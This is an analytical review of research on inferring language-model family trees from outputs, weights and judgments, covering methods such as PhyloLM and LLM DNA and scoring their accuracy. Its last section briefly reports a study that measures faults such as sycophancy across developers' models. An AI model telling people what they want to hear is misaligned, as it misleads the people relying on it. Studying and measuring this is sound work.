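TRACE-Set avoids this by ignoring the size of the gains. It lists the tasks on which each model beats the root by more than a threshold, then looks for a parent whose list is the same except for one missing task. In the example, the translation model's list is {math, translation}, so its parent is the model with {math}. Ogawa and colleagues chose the threshold for each configuration using the known parents in the other four, a tuning step that TRACE-Edge doesn't need.

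### Results with and without the training examples

Ogawa and colleagues ran the comparison with two kinds of test material, or probes: examples the models had trained on and held-out examples from the same datasets. The star baseline attaches every model directly to the root.

| Probes and method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Extra round | Only summaries | All: parent | All: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
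| Star baseline | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Training: output disagreement | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.553 |
| Training: TRACE-Edge | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.740 | 0.707 |
| Training: TRACE-Set | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| Held-out: output disagreement | 0.633 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.507 | 0.468 |
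| Held-out: TRACE-Edge | 0.667 | 0.233 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.618 |
| Held-out: TRACE-Set | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.733 | 0.500 | 0.665 |

With training examples, TRACE-Set recovered all five of the larger Llama trees exactly. This can't be luck, because seven models with a fixed root can form 7⁵ = 16,807 different trees. In the same trees, TRACE-Edge found an average of four of the six parents, the score it would get by always attaching the math model's two children to the base. Ogawa and colleagues mention that the gain on math was far larger than on other tasks, so the weakness described above may be part of the reason.

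With held-out examples, TRACE-Edge's advantage over output disagreement nearly disappears. It leads by 0.05 on average and in four of the five configurations, but with the larger Llama it does worse than the star baseline. The five trees in a configuration share their shape and tasks, so they are closer to repeated runs of one test than to five separate tests, and a lead in four of five configurations could easily happen by chance.

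The drop probably occurs because the inherited signal depends on the exact training examples. With those examples as probes, a model showed a gain on an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases. With held-out examples, the share fell to 46%, about chance. The gain from a model's own last round still appeared on held-out examples in 25 of 32 cases. A child therefore seems to inherit its parent's familiarity with particular examples more reliably than any general improvement at the task.

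This limits the method on public models, because few uploaders name their training data, and without the name nobody can choose the right examples.

In a test that withheld the root, Ogawa and colleagues guessed that it was the model whose log-likelihood varied least across tasks, since each round of training should favor one task over the others. The guess was right for 22 of 25 trees with training examples and 15 of 25 with held-out ones. Parent-match accuracy with training examples was 0.782 for TRACE-Set, 0.710 for TRACE-Edge and 0.590 for output disagreement. With held-out examples, all three were below half, at 0.402, 0.475 and 0.433. The output-disagreement tree also relied on log-likelihoods in this test, because they were used to guess the root.

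The methods ranked differently on another tree, in which training updated all the weights. With training examples, both TRACE methods found every parent and output disagreement scored 0.967. With held-out examples, output disagreement scored 0.867, compared with 0.500 for TRACE-Edge and 0.333 for TRACE-Set. This is only one tree, trained with five seeds, but it suggests that results from LoRA fine-tunes may underestimate how well a symmetric behavioral distance works on other kinds of fine-tunes.

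### What the design makes easier

The experiment shows that outputs can contain enough information to recover which models descend from which, at least when researchers know what to test for. But the conditions are unusually favorable. All the fine-tunes in a tree share their training settings, so one model's gains are comparable with another's. The researchers also know every task. And each model has learned a different combination of tasks, which TRACE-Set requires. Two siblings trained on the same data would have the same list of learned tasks, and the method couldn't tell which was the parent of a later model.

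These trees also include every ancestor. In the four-model example, suppose the math model were unavailable but another of its children, which gained 0.1 on data-to-text, were present. As the translation model's parent, this sibling would score 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, higher than the base's 0.2, so the tree would show the translation model as its sibling's child. TRACE-Edge can't report that the real parent is missing, because it must give every model a parent.

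The trees also have at most nine models, so they don't show how accuracy changes in a collection of hundreds, where each model has many more possible parents.

### Trees recovered from weights

When Ogawa and colleagues measured distances between the models' weight updates instead of their outputs, the minimum spanning tree contained every correct link in every tree. With the root supplied, parent-match accuracy would be 1. The errors of the output-disagreement tree therefore come from using outputs, and a better tree-building method alone would not have avoided them.

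Geometry may explain the difference. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that separate fine-tuning runs usually move a model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Two siblings that each move a distance of 1 from their parent therefore end up about 1.41 (√2) apart, so each is closer to the parent than to the other. Behavior doesn't have to follow this pattern. In Ogawa and colleagues' trees, the grandchildren's tasks all appear in both branches, so each grandchild has a cousin last trained on the same task. The two may give similar answers even though their weights are far apart.

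Larger purpose-built collections exist for image models. For *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) trained more than 500 models with known parents. Their four main groups each contain 105 models in five trees. Weight distance is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models is the parent. To determine this, they added kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, which tends to rise during general training and fall during specialized fine-tuning.

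The researchers counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 1.0 for LoRA fine-tunes with adapters of varying size, 0.96 with adapters of one size, 0.94 for full fine-tuning and 0.83 for a mixture of the two kinds of training. A much larger tree, with 121 models in five generations, still scored 0.79. However, the method requires the kind of training each model received as input. For five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers had to reverse the rule because the later versions were improved general models.

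A rule for telling which of two models is the parent can work in controlled training but fail on published models. In *Neural Phylogeny*, Yu and Wang (2025) found that the overall size of the weights grew steadily as they trained and fine-tuned eight image classifiers. They therefore assumed that the parent in each pair was the model with the smaller weights. On published models, this was right for 95% to 97% of Stable Diffusion pairs and 89% of Llama 2 pairs, but only 58% of Llama 3 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

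Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, trained more than 500 image classifiers, some of them over four generations. Their similarity score uses both the models' weights and their responses to chosen images, and was trained on known parent–child pairs. The score was typically 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent, 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent and at most about 0.20 for an unrelated model. For language models, they used published fine-tunes, with sibling pairs in place of grandparent–grandchild pairs. Siblings are also two steps apart, but neither descends from the other, so this substitution can't show whether the score distinguishes ancestors from other relatives.

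They also tested distillation by training a small network on the outputs of a protected model's fine-tune. They then used the small network's outputs to train another network with the protected model's architecture and starting weights. The method still detected a link to the protected model in 76% of cases when the small network was fairly accurate, and in 36% when it was less accurate. Copying behavior alone can therefore make a model look like a descendant, even after the inherited weights are gone.

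The order of a base model's training data provides a different kind of asymmetry. Models memorize later examples better, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for this pattern in other models. It reports p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models. The test uses the order from one model's training run, so swapping the two models gives a different test. But a grandchild could carry the same pattern as a child, so the test identifies an ancestor, not necessarily the parent.

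None of the purpose-built language-model trees contains a merge, but Bin Adil and Aamir tested merges whose makers had published the exact recipe. A merge's weights are close to a weighted average of its parents' weights, so they could estimate each parent's proportion by regression on a small sample of the weights. For one merge, the estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. For another, whose proportions changed from layer to layer, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the recipe. There is no similar formula for outputs, and the merges that Chen and colleagues tested seldom behaved like an average of their parents, so a behavioral distance probably can't recover these proportions.

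## Open-weight releases with published parents

Published models are a harder test than purpose-built ones because their makers used different data, settings and amounts of training, and often disclosed little about them. Two studies have each compared more than a hundred such models. PhyloLM (Yax et al., ICLR 2025) introduced the approach, and LLM DNA (Wu et al., ICLR 2026) used PhyloLM as its baseline. Both studies report that their trees group models of the same family together, but neither gives a score for a tree of more than five models.

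### PhyloLM's distance

Population geneticists describe a population by how common each variant of a gene is. Yax and colleagues treat a model as a population, a prompt as a gene and each possible completion as a variant.

Two completions match if their first four characters are the same. Models divide text into tokens differently, so one may write "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den". Both completions begin with "Bide", so they match. Comparing so few characters also creates false matches, since "The cat" and "The derivative" both begin with "The" and a space.

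Let P₁(a|g) be the share of the first model's 32 answers to prompt g that begin with the characters a. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)² ),

where each sum runs over all 128 prompts and all completions. The distance is D = −log S.

Suppose there are only two prompts, and both models always give the same completion to the first. On the second, one model splits evenly between completions x and y, and the other between x and z. The numerator is 1 + 0.25 and each sum of squares is 1 + 0.5, so S = 1.25/1.5 = 0.83 and D = 0.18. Computing S for each prompt and averaging would give 0.75. The pooled formula gives a higher value because prompts with predictable answers add more to the sums.

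With a small number of samples, N, models look farther apart than they are. If R is the chance that two answers by one model to the same prompt match, two separate runs of that model have a similarity of only about

R / (R + (1 − R)/N).

For R = 0.1, this is 0.10 with one sample, 0.78 with 32 and 0.93 with 128. Yax and colleagues also observed that with few samples, every model looked unlike every other.

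This bias hardly affects the branching of their trees because they used neighbor joining, though it can change the branching under average linkage. After the logarithm, the bias adds the same amount to all of a given model's distances. These additions change Q equally for every pair, so the same pair still joins first, and only the branches leading to single models get longer.

The similarity scores also contain random error. Yax and colleagues ran eight different sets of prompts on OpenAI's five smallest models and found that a similarity typically varied by about 0.04. If the error is as large for dissimilar models, the logarithm used to compute distance magnifies it. A drop in similarity from 0.90 to 0.86 adds 0.05 to the distance, but a drop from 0.10 to 0.06 adds 0.51. The branches that separate one developer's models from another's may therefore be the least reliable part of the tree.

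### Five descendants of Mistral 7B

Yax and colleagues made one exact comparison with a documented lineage. It involves nine models, five of which have no descendants in the set:

```
Mistral 7B
  +-- Zephyr 7B Beta ---- DocsGPT
  |
  +-- OpenChat 3.5 --+--- TenyxChat
  |                  +--- MedChat
  |
  +-- OpenHermes 2.5 -+-- NeuralHermes
                      +-- H4rmoniousAnthea
```

Neighbor joining used only the distances among the five models on the right. It recovered the whole tree with math prompts, but with code prompts it got the branching right and misplaced the root.

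Every unrooted binary tree of five models consists of two pairs and one model left over. A tree passes the check if it pairs TenyxChat with MedChat and NeuralHermes with H4rmoniousAnthea, leaving DocsGPT unpaired. A random tree has a 1 in 15 chance of passing. The second set of prompts makes it less likely that the result was due to chance in how the prompts were worded, but it tested the same five models, so the evidence still comes from only one lineage.

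The correct root adds almost nothing. In the documented tree the root is a three-way branching at Mistral 7B, and the unrooted tree has three branching points where software could put it. Two random choices would include at least one correct root 5 times in 9. (The 105 rooted trees of five models all have a two-way root, so they aren't the right comparison here.)

The five models are also a fairly easy case, because their documented parents give no reason to group them differently than their purpose does. The same collection included a harder case. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B each have a chat descendant (the version 1.1 models) and a code descendant (CodeGemma 2B and CodeGemma 7B-IT). The two 2B descendants should pair up if behavior follows inherited weights, while the two chat models should pair up, as should the two code models, if it follows purpose. Yax and colleagues had the distances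 for all four but didn't report this comparison.

### Larger trees without a score

The main tree of PhyloLM contains 111 open models and 14 OpenAI models that accept a prompt without adding text to it. A second tree contains the closed models behind chat interfaces, which bring the number of closed models to 45. Yax and colleagues report no cophenetic correlation, Robinson–Foulds distance or adjusted Rand index for either tree. They say in the abstract that the trees capture known relationships "satisfactorily", and they support this by describing the picture.

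In that description, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models form clear clusters, and the Llama models also separate by version and size. Falcon, OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 models are more mixed. Yax and colleagues attribute the overlap between OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B to Common Crawl.

That explanation is plausible but untested, and the amount of mixing depends on the prompts. With code prompts, Pythia has its own branch, while OPT, GPT-3 and some Falcon models remain close together. Shared web text might matter less when a model is completing code. These models are also mostly older, and weak models may resemble one another because they make similar mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models of similar ability trained on different data.

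The family labels also make the task easier than it looks. All eight OPT models in the collection were trained from scratch, as were 11 of the 20 Qwen models, so clustering the OPT models together can't show that the method detects inherited weights.

Within families, the inferred parents are sometimes wrong. Yax and colleagues note that Falcon-7B looks closer to Falcon-40B, which has different weights, than to its own fine-tune, Falcon-7B-Instruct. Falcon-40B likewise looks closer to Falcon-7B than to its own fine-tune. Checking only whether the Falcon models are grouped together would count this as a success. By contrast, each of the three Dolly models, which Databricks fine-tuned from Pythia, has an above-average similarity to the Pythia model of its own size.

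Yax and colleagues included Mistral 7B twice, once run directly and once through Mistral's chat service, and the two did not appear close together. In a tree of all the models, the chat models shared one branch with little visible structure. How a researcher accesses a model can therefore affect its position more than which model it is, which justifies drawing separate trees. Distances based on whole answers may be less sensitive to the method of access. When Wu and colleagues removed the chat formatting from their prompts, their accuracy at recognizing related models rose by only one to three percentage points, within the noise.

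The systematic scores in PhyloLM are for predicting ability. Yax and colleagues used the similarities between models to predict results on six benchmarks, each time for a model family that they had left out of the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.68. The distances therefore contain useful information about the models, but the result is mixed for lineage. If similar distances go with similar ability, the tree may group two unrelated models because they are about equally good.

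### LLM DNA and the prediction of declared links

Wu and colleagues represent each model by 128 numbers, which they call its DNA. They drew 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, collected one answer to each from every model, and joined the embeddings of a model's 600 answers into one long list. They shortened this list to 128 numbers by multiplying it by a table of random numbers, using the same table for every model. The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their short lists.

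Random weights can approximately preserve the distances between models because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem in geometry. Each of the 128 results is a randomly weighted sum of the full list. A single sum estimates the distance between two models poorly, but errors tend to cancel across many sums. With 128 sums, the typical error in a distance is about 6%, which is small for comparing unrelated models but could reverse the distance ranking of close relatives.

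Wu and colleagues also prove that when one model evolves from another, the two models' DNA is close, a property they call inheritance. They define an evolution as any change that leaves a model's behavior within a set distance of the original. Two independently trained models that behaved alike would also satisfy this definition, and either could count as evolved from the other. The proof shows that DNA preserves behavioral distance, but only the experiments test whether that distance follows lineage.

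The main experiment used 305 open models from 153 organizations. Hugging Face's records provided 83 related pairs, and another 83 pairs drawn at random served as unrelated ones. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, was trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest, with results averaged over five runs. PhyloLM's distances went into the same kind of classifier, so the experiment didn't test its tree.

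| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.492 |
| Same organization means related | 0.593 | 0.759 | 0.329 | 0.606 |
| PhyloLM distances | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.812 | 0.788 |
| LLM DNA, Qwen3 embeddings | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.957 | 0.979 |
| LLM DNA, BGE embeddings | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.982 | 0.992 |

Precision is the share of pairs the classifier labels as related that have a declared link, and recall is the share of declared links that the classifier finds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated one.

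LLM DNA scores far above both baselines. The choice of embedding model doesn't explain the gap. Many of the 305 models are Qwen models, so a Qwen embedding model might have had an advantage, but BGE, a much smaller model from another developer, did just as well.

Each test set has only about 33 pairs, so a single pair changes accuracy by about three percentage points. An accuracy of 0.919 on one test set would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.97. Averaging five runs narrows this somewhat, though all five draw on the same 166 pairs. Wu and colleagues divided the data by pair, so the same model or family can appear in both training and test sets. Accuracy may be lower for families not in the training set.

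Random pairs are also easy to reject, because most combine models with little in common. In a harder version of the test, Wu and colleagues used only models that share the Qwen2 tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. PhyloLM's accuracy on these pairs was 0.755, and LLM DNA's was 0.834 to 0.869. Judging by the precision of random guessing, about 68% of the pairs were related, so a classifier that labeled every pair related would score about 0.68. LLM DNA's lead over PhyloLM was also no larger than the variation between PhyloLM's runs.

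Half of the pairs in the main test were related, a much higher share than in a real collection. The precision and recall with Qwen3 embeddings imply that the classifier wrongly links about 11% of unrelated pairs. The 305 models form 46,360 pairs, of which only 83 have a declared relationship. At that 11% rate, the classifier would link about 5,000 of the remaining pairs. Some of these would be real relationships that nobody recorded, but finding them would require checking all 5,000.

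Wu and colleagues did examine some of these errors and concluded that many came from gaps in Hugging Face's records. They list 15 pairs as examples of undocumented relationships. Nine of these join two of Alibaba's own Qwen releases of different sizes or generations, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These are related as products, but that doesn't mean that one inherited the other's weights. Three others involve third-party models that appear to build on Qwen. The last three are hard to explain as ancestry:

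- rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct
- rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b
- Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B

The format of the answers may be one cause. Wu and colleagues kept any visible reasoning as part of an answer, so two models may look alike only because both reason at length. Without further evidence, these three pairs are better counted as mistakes. Reclassifying errors as discoveries also has the problem described earlier for labels, since nobody looked for mistakes among the pairs that the classifier got right.

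### Stable distances and a tree read by eye

To test whether the distances depend on the prompts, Wu and colleagues computed each model's DNA twice, using two sets of 200 questions from different benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.78. They call this a Mantel test, although they describe taking random pairs of models and don't mention shuffling the model names. With so many models and such a high correlation, shuffling probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

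The test compares two sets of behavioral distances, so it can't show agreement with lineage. It also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the structure doesn't depend on the questions. A correlation of 0.78 means that the two sets share about 61% of their variation, so the trees could still differ considerably. Replacing the second set with a table of documented steps would have measured agreement with lineage, and Hugging Face's records provide some of those steps.

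Wu and colleagues give no score for the neighbor-joining tree itself. They report that families stay together, that early encoder–decoder models such as Google's Flan-T5 lead to the now standard decoder-only designs, and that the tree runs from 2023 to 2025. In their ICLR slides, they write that it "Correctly groups models by family", also without a number.

Interpreting the tree as a record of time depends on where the root is, and midpoint rooting places it by distance alone. A group of models that behaves very differently from the rest tends to end up near one side of the root, whatever its age. Flan-T5 is both old and unusual in design, so either could explain its position. Comparing each model's distance from the root with its release date would give a score for this interpretation.

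Wu and colleagues also infer from the longer branches that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama. But branch length measures the amount of change, and calculating a rate also requires knowing how long that change took. Even the amount is hard to interpret, because they found in their own experiment that ten training examples can move a model almost as far as ten thousand.

Wu and colleagues interpret the relationship between Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Orca-2-13B differently from a map and a tree. On their two-dimensional map of the 305 models, Vicuna is among the Llama base models and Orca is among the Llama chat models, and they take these positions as clues to the models' different parents. In discussing the tree, they write that the two models cluster tightly and share a lineage. PhyloLM's table of parents lists the first Llama 7B as the parent of Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Llama 2 7B as the parent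 of Orca-2-7B, the smaller version of Orca. It lists both Llamas as trained from scratch. If Orca-2-13B also comes from Llama 2, the tight cluster reflects the parents' shared developer rather than shared weights.

Another figure shows eight models, four related to Llama 2 7B and four independent of it, with a classifier's curved boundary between the groups. This type of classifier can separate any eight distinct points, however they are labeled, so the clean separation proves little.

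### What a comparable report would contain

Both studies already have most of what is needed to score a tree. The first requirement is a reference tree, published with its sources. PhyloLM's table lists a parent for about 70 of the 111 open models, which is enough to build a reference tree with many polytomies. The table would need some checking first. For instance, it lists Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as trained from scratch, although that model is a fine-tune of Mixtral-8x7B.

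The report should then choose a score that suits this reference, such as the corrected Robinson–Foulds distance. The ordinary distance also works for the five Mistral descendants, because their unrooted reference tree is binary. For them, the ordinary distance is 0 out of a maximum of 4.

That number means little without a random baseline. The 15 possible trees of five models have an average distance of 3.2 from the documented tree, so 0 is a good result. But a random tree would match perfectly 1 time in 15, which is still above the customary 0.05 significance threshold. For families in the large tree, shuffling the labels in PhyloLM's table would give a nearest-neighbor accuracy of about 10%, which any tree resembling the published description would easily beat.

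The stricter test described earlier, which shuffles names only within one developer's releases, can also be run here. PhyloLM includes seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, each as a base model and a chat model. The test would measure how close each chat model is to its own base, then compare the result with every other one-to-one matching of chat models to bases. There are 5,040 possible matchings, so the p-value could be as low as 0.0002. Size could still explain a low p-value, since a chat model might resemble its base mainly because the two are equally capable.

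A researcher can compute an interval without new queries by bootstrapping the 128 prompts and reporting how often each documented group appears in the resulting trees. This would show whether the mixing of OPT, Pythia and Falcon is stable or depends on a few prompts.

*TokenPrint* (2026), a later study of model fingerprints, comes closer to this standard, although it scores pairs of models rather than a tree. Its measure separates pairs within a lineage group from pairs across groups with an AUC of 0.859 (permutation test, p < 0.0001). The AUC ranges from 0.820 to 0.903 when one group is left out at a time, and is 0.832 without the large Qwen group. The study also compares its method with a similarity measure modeled on PhyloLM's, using 26 models. Only one fine-tune in that subset had its documented base model available, and both methods ranked that base first, so this part of the comparison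 can't show which method is better at finding parents.

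## Served models, where the label is often only the developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to most of their models without publishing the weights, so researchers can usually check a tree of such models only against the developers' names. A high score then shows that models from the same developer behave alike, but not why.

### A census of 165 models

Bruckner's July 2026 census covered 165 models through OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. It used 40 prompts, made up of ten one-word tasks in each of four languages. Bruckner averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence over these prompts, built a tree with average linkage, and compared it with 19 family labels.

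Models give distinctive one-word answers. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, compared with 0.463 for answers from two different models.

The company that runs a model also affects its answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of deployments in which two companies served the same model, and found a median distance of 0.227. Ten of the pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner describes these ten as further apart than two distinct models typically are, but this threshold is too low to show that. For example, GPT-4 served by Microsoft's Azure was 0.392 from GPT-4 served by OpenAI, which is below the typical distance between different models. A difference of this size could still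 move a model to another branch.

The three published scores seem to contradict each other:

| Score | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cophenetic correlation | 0.886 | The tree and its own distances |
| Adjusted Rand index, 19 groups | 0.023 | Groups cut from the tree and the family labels |
| Nearest-neighbor accuracy | 59.5% (18.4% by chance) | Each model's closest neighbor and the family labels |

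The first score doesn't use the labels. The other two do, and one is far above chance while the other is close to it.

Bruckner also reports nearest-neighbor results for the nine labels with at least eight models. Recall is the share of a family's models whose closest neighbor has the same label. Precision is the share of models that belong to a family, out of all models whose closest neighbor is in that family. The last column is calculated from recall.

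| Family | Models | Precision | Recall | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 22 |
| GPT | 21 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 19 |
| "Other" | 17 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Mistral | 16 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 13 |
| Claude | 12 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 7 |
| GLM | 12 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Llama | 12 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 7 |
| Gemini | 11 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 6 |

These add up to 91 correct matches. The overall accuracy of 59.5% is 97 correct out of 163, so the 24 models in smaller families account for only 6. Their 25% accuracy is well below the rate for most large families, although a model with only one or two others in its family would rarely match a relative by chance.

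The method correctly matched 32 of 44 models (73%) in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which are mostly closed, and 58 of 78 (74%) in the five families that are mostly open-weight. It therefore identifies developers about equally well whether or not outsiders can inspect the weights.

Qwen's precision of 0.50 implies that about 44 models had a Qwen model as their closest neighbor, and that about 22 of these came from other families. A large family offers more chances for an accidental match. Some of the 22 may also have Qwen ancestry missing from their labels, as Bruckner suspects of a few.

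### Why the groups score near zero

Bruckner gives two reasons for the ARI of 0.023: the labels include the catch-all "other" and "several singletons", and relatives are close neighbors without forming compact groups. The first reason can't account for much, because 163 of the 165 models share a label with at least one other model. Only two can be singletons, and a singleton adds no same-family pairs.

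The "other" label also has little effect. The earlier estimate of just under 0.94 put each of the 17 models labeled "other" in its own group, which would take 35 groups. With only 19 groups, most of the 17 have to share a group with another family. If they are spread over the other families in proportion to size, the ARI is about 0.83. Even if they all join the largest families, where they add the most wrong pairs, it stays near 0.8, which is still far above 0.023. Both estimates assume that the eight small families have three models each, which hardly affects the result.

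The cut is a more likely cause. As in the 20-model example, it may separate the 18 unusual models and leave the other 147 together. With groups of those sizes, the ARI couldn't exceed 0.05, however well the tree arranged the families inside the large group. A score of 0.023 would be about half that maximum.

Groups of equal size would be harder to reconcile with the nearest-neighbor result. Nineteen groups of eight or nine models contain 636 pairs, and at an ARI of 0.023 only about 77 of them would be relatives. The 97 models with a relative as closest neighbor already form at least 49 pairs, and average linkage tends to join close neighbors early.

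The sizes of the 19 groups would show which explanation is right, and Bruckner has released the data needed to compute them. If one group holds most of the models, the 0.023 reflects where the tree was cut.

### A map of 32 recent models

In August 2026, Qiao and colleagues published a smaller map of models from six developers: eight Claude models, four Gemini models, and five each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Mistral series. They compared the models in three ways, using the same answers each time.

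The first distance is the per-prompt average described earlier. The second condenses a pair's 10,000 differences into one number that follows the main pattern of variation across prompts. The third, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, measures how similar each model's answers are to one another, then looks for the best fit between two models' patterns of similarity, without matching the prompts. Qiao and colleagues used only 256 prompts for it to keep the computation manageable.

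| Distance | Closest neighbor from the same family | Rank correlation with the first distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference per prompt | 21 of 32 | 1.00 |
| Main pattern of disagreement | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

Shuffled labels would give about 5 matches, so all three distances are related to the developer. But the count falls by a third from the first distance to the third. Under the third distance, Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs with Qwen3.7-Max, and one of the Claude Opus models pairs with GPT-5.2. A tree's agreement with developer labels can therefore depend heavily on the distance, even when the same answers are used.

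The choice of embedding model matters less. Qiao and colleagues repeated the first comparison with three other embedding models, none from a developer in the study, and found 19 to 22 matches. A measure based on the individual tokens of each answer gave 28 of the 32 models the same closest neighbor as before.

All these checks reuse a single set of answers, so they can't detect a problem in how the models produced those answers. For instance, every embedding model places Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-2 furthest from everything else. GPT-2's position is easy to understand because it dates from 2019 and was never a chat model. The Qwen model is from 2024 and might be unusual, but a faulty deployment would produce the same result. Collecting its answers again from another provider would help to show which explanation is right.

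The average-linkage tree also splits off these two first. Several of the later groups mix models from different developers, especially recent models. The four-point defect averages 0.015 of the largest distance, but its maximum is 0.12 to 0.16, depending on whether the comparison uses whole answers or tokens. For whole answers, the defect is about 1.7 on average and 14 at most, while the closest two models in the study are 6.8 apart. The distances are therefore close to a tree overall, but for some sets of four models no tree fits well, and the branching among them is unreliable.

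### Whether recent models are becoming more alike

Qiao and colleagues suggest that the mixing occurs because developers' models are converging. They found that a model's average distance to other developers' models falls with release date, with a correlation between −0.52 and −0.55 for all four embedding models.

This trend depends heavily on GPT-2, which is far from the other models in both behavior and release date. Dropping it would remove about 70% of the variation in release dates, so it could create most of the correlation by itself. The analysis needs to be repeated without it.

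The uneven spread of release dates is another problem. Most of the models are from 2025 or 2026, and each model is compared with all the others, old and new. If all developers' models changed in the same direction at the same rate, and models released at the same time were always equally far apart, there would be no convergence. A 2026 model would still have a lower average distance than a 2024 model, because more of the collection is from around its own time. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would avoid this.

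The prompts could also produce the trend. They come from benchmarks, and most have a correct answer, so even unrelated models will answer more alike as they improve. Two unrelated models that each answer half the questions correctly will both be right on about 25% of them. If each reaches 90%, both will be right on about 81%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this effect by counting only questions that both models got wrong. They used published multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate pairs of models agreed more often, even if they came from different developers.

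This supports some real convergence among capable models, though part of the agreement may come from errors in the tests. If a question's official answer is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be scored as making the same error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors". Checking the answer key on questions where the best models agree would show how much of the agreement comes from this.

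Convergence would make trees less useful for recent models in particular. Both algorithms need relatives to be closer to each other than to similar models from other developers, though not close in absolute terms. As the differences between developers shrink, random variation in the answers is more likely to make a model look closer to another developer's model than to its own relatives.

### Grading habits

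Some studies group models by their judgments instead of their wording. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models from four developers grade 6,081 student answers from a programming course, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Jukiewicz then computed the rank correlation between each pair of models' grades, subtracted it from 1 to get a distance, and built a tree from these distances.

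The study describes six groups:

- GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano
- GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini
- all five Gemini models
- both DeepSeek models
- Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1
- GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fit none of the other groups

Jukiewicz gives no score against developer labels, but the ARI calculated from the lists is 0.58. It rises to 0.83 if the GPT-4 and GPT-5 models count as separate families. The groups therefore follow release series more closely than developers, and scoring against developer names alone would treat the separation of GPT-4 from GPT-5 as an error.

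These data also allow a test of grading strictness, one simple kind of answer style. The published counts show how many times each model gave 0, 0.5 and 1. If strictness explained the groups, models with similar counts should come from the same developer. But only 5 of the 18 models have their closest match, by counts, from the same developer, which is exactly the average for shuffled labels. The tree also groups DeepSeek Reasoner with DeepSeek Chat, although Reasoner gave 3,579 zeros and Chat gave 1,956. Related models are similar in which student answers they grade higher or lower.

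Jukiewicz reports that a second clustering, based on the counts alone, produced similar groups. This is hard to believe because DeepSeek Reasoner's counts are closest to GPT-5 nano's and far from DeepSeek Chat's.

Models from different developers can also agree in their judgments. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), nine models gave verdicts on cancer treatment decisions. GLM-5.1 agreed with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus about as often as with its own predecessor, GLM-5 (0.801 and 0.800). GLM was the most cleanly separated family in Bruckner's census, so how distinct a family is may depend on the behavior measured.

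### Values and attitudes

In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 scales. Each item was a short scenario with a blank, and the model chose one of five options to fill it. Fourteen scales measure faults, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or false balance. The other four measure attitudes with no correct answer, such as a model's view of existing institutions.

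Bosnjakovic ranked five developers by their models' average score on each scale. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.527 across the 14 faults (p = 6 × 10⁻⁶). Anthropic usually had the lowest scores and Meta the highest.

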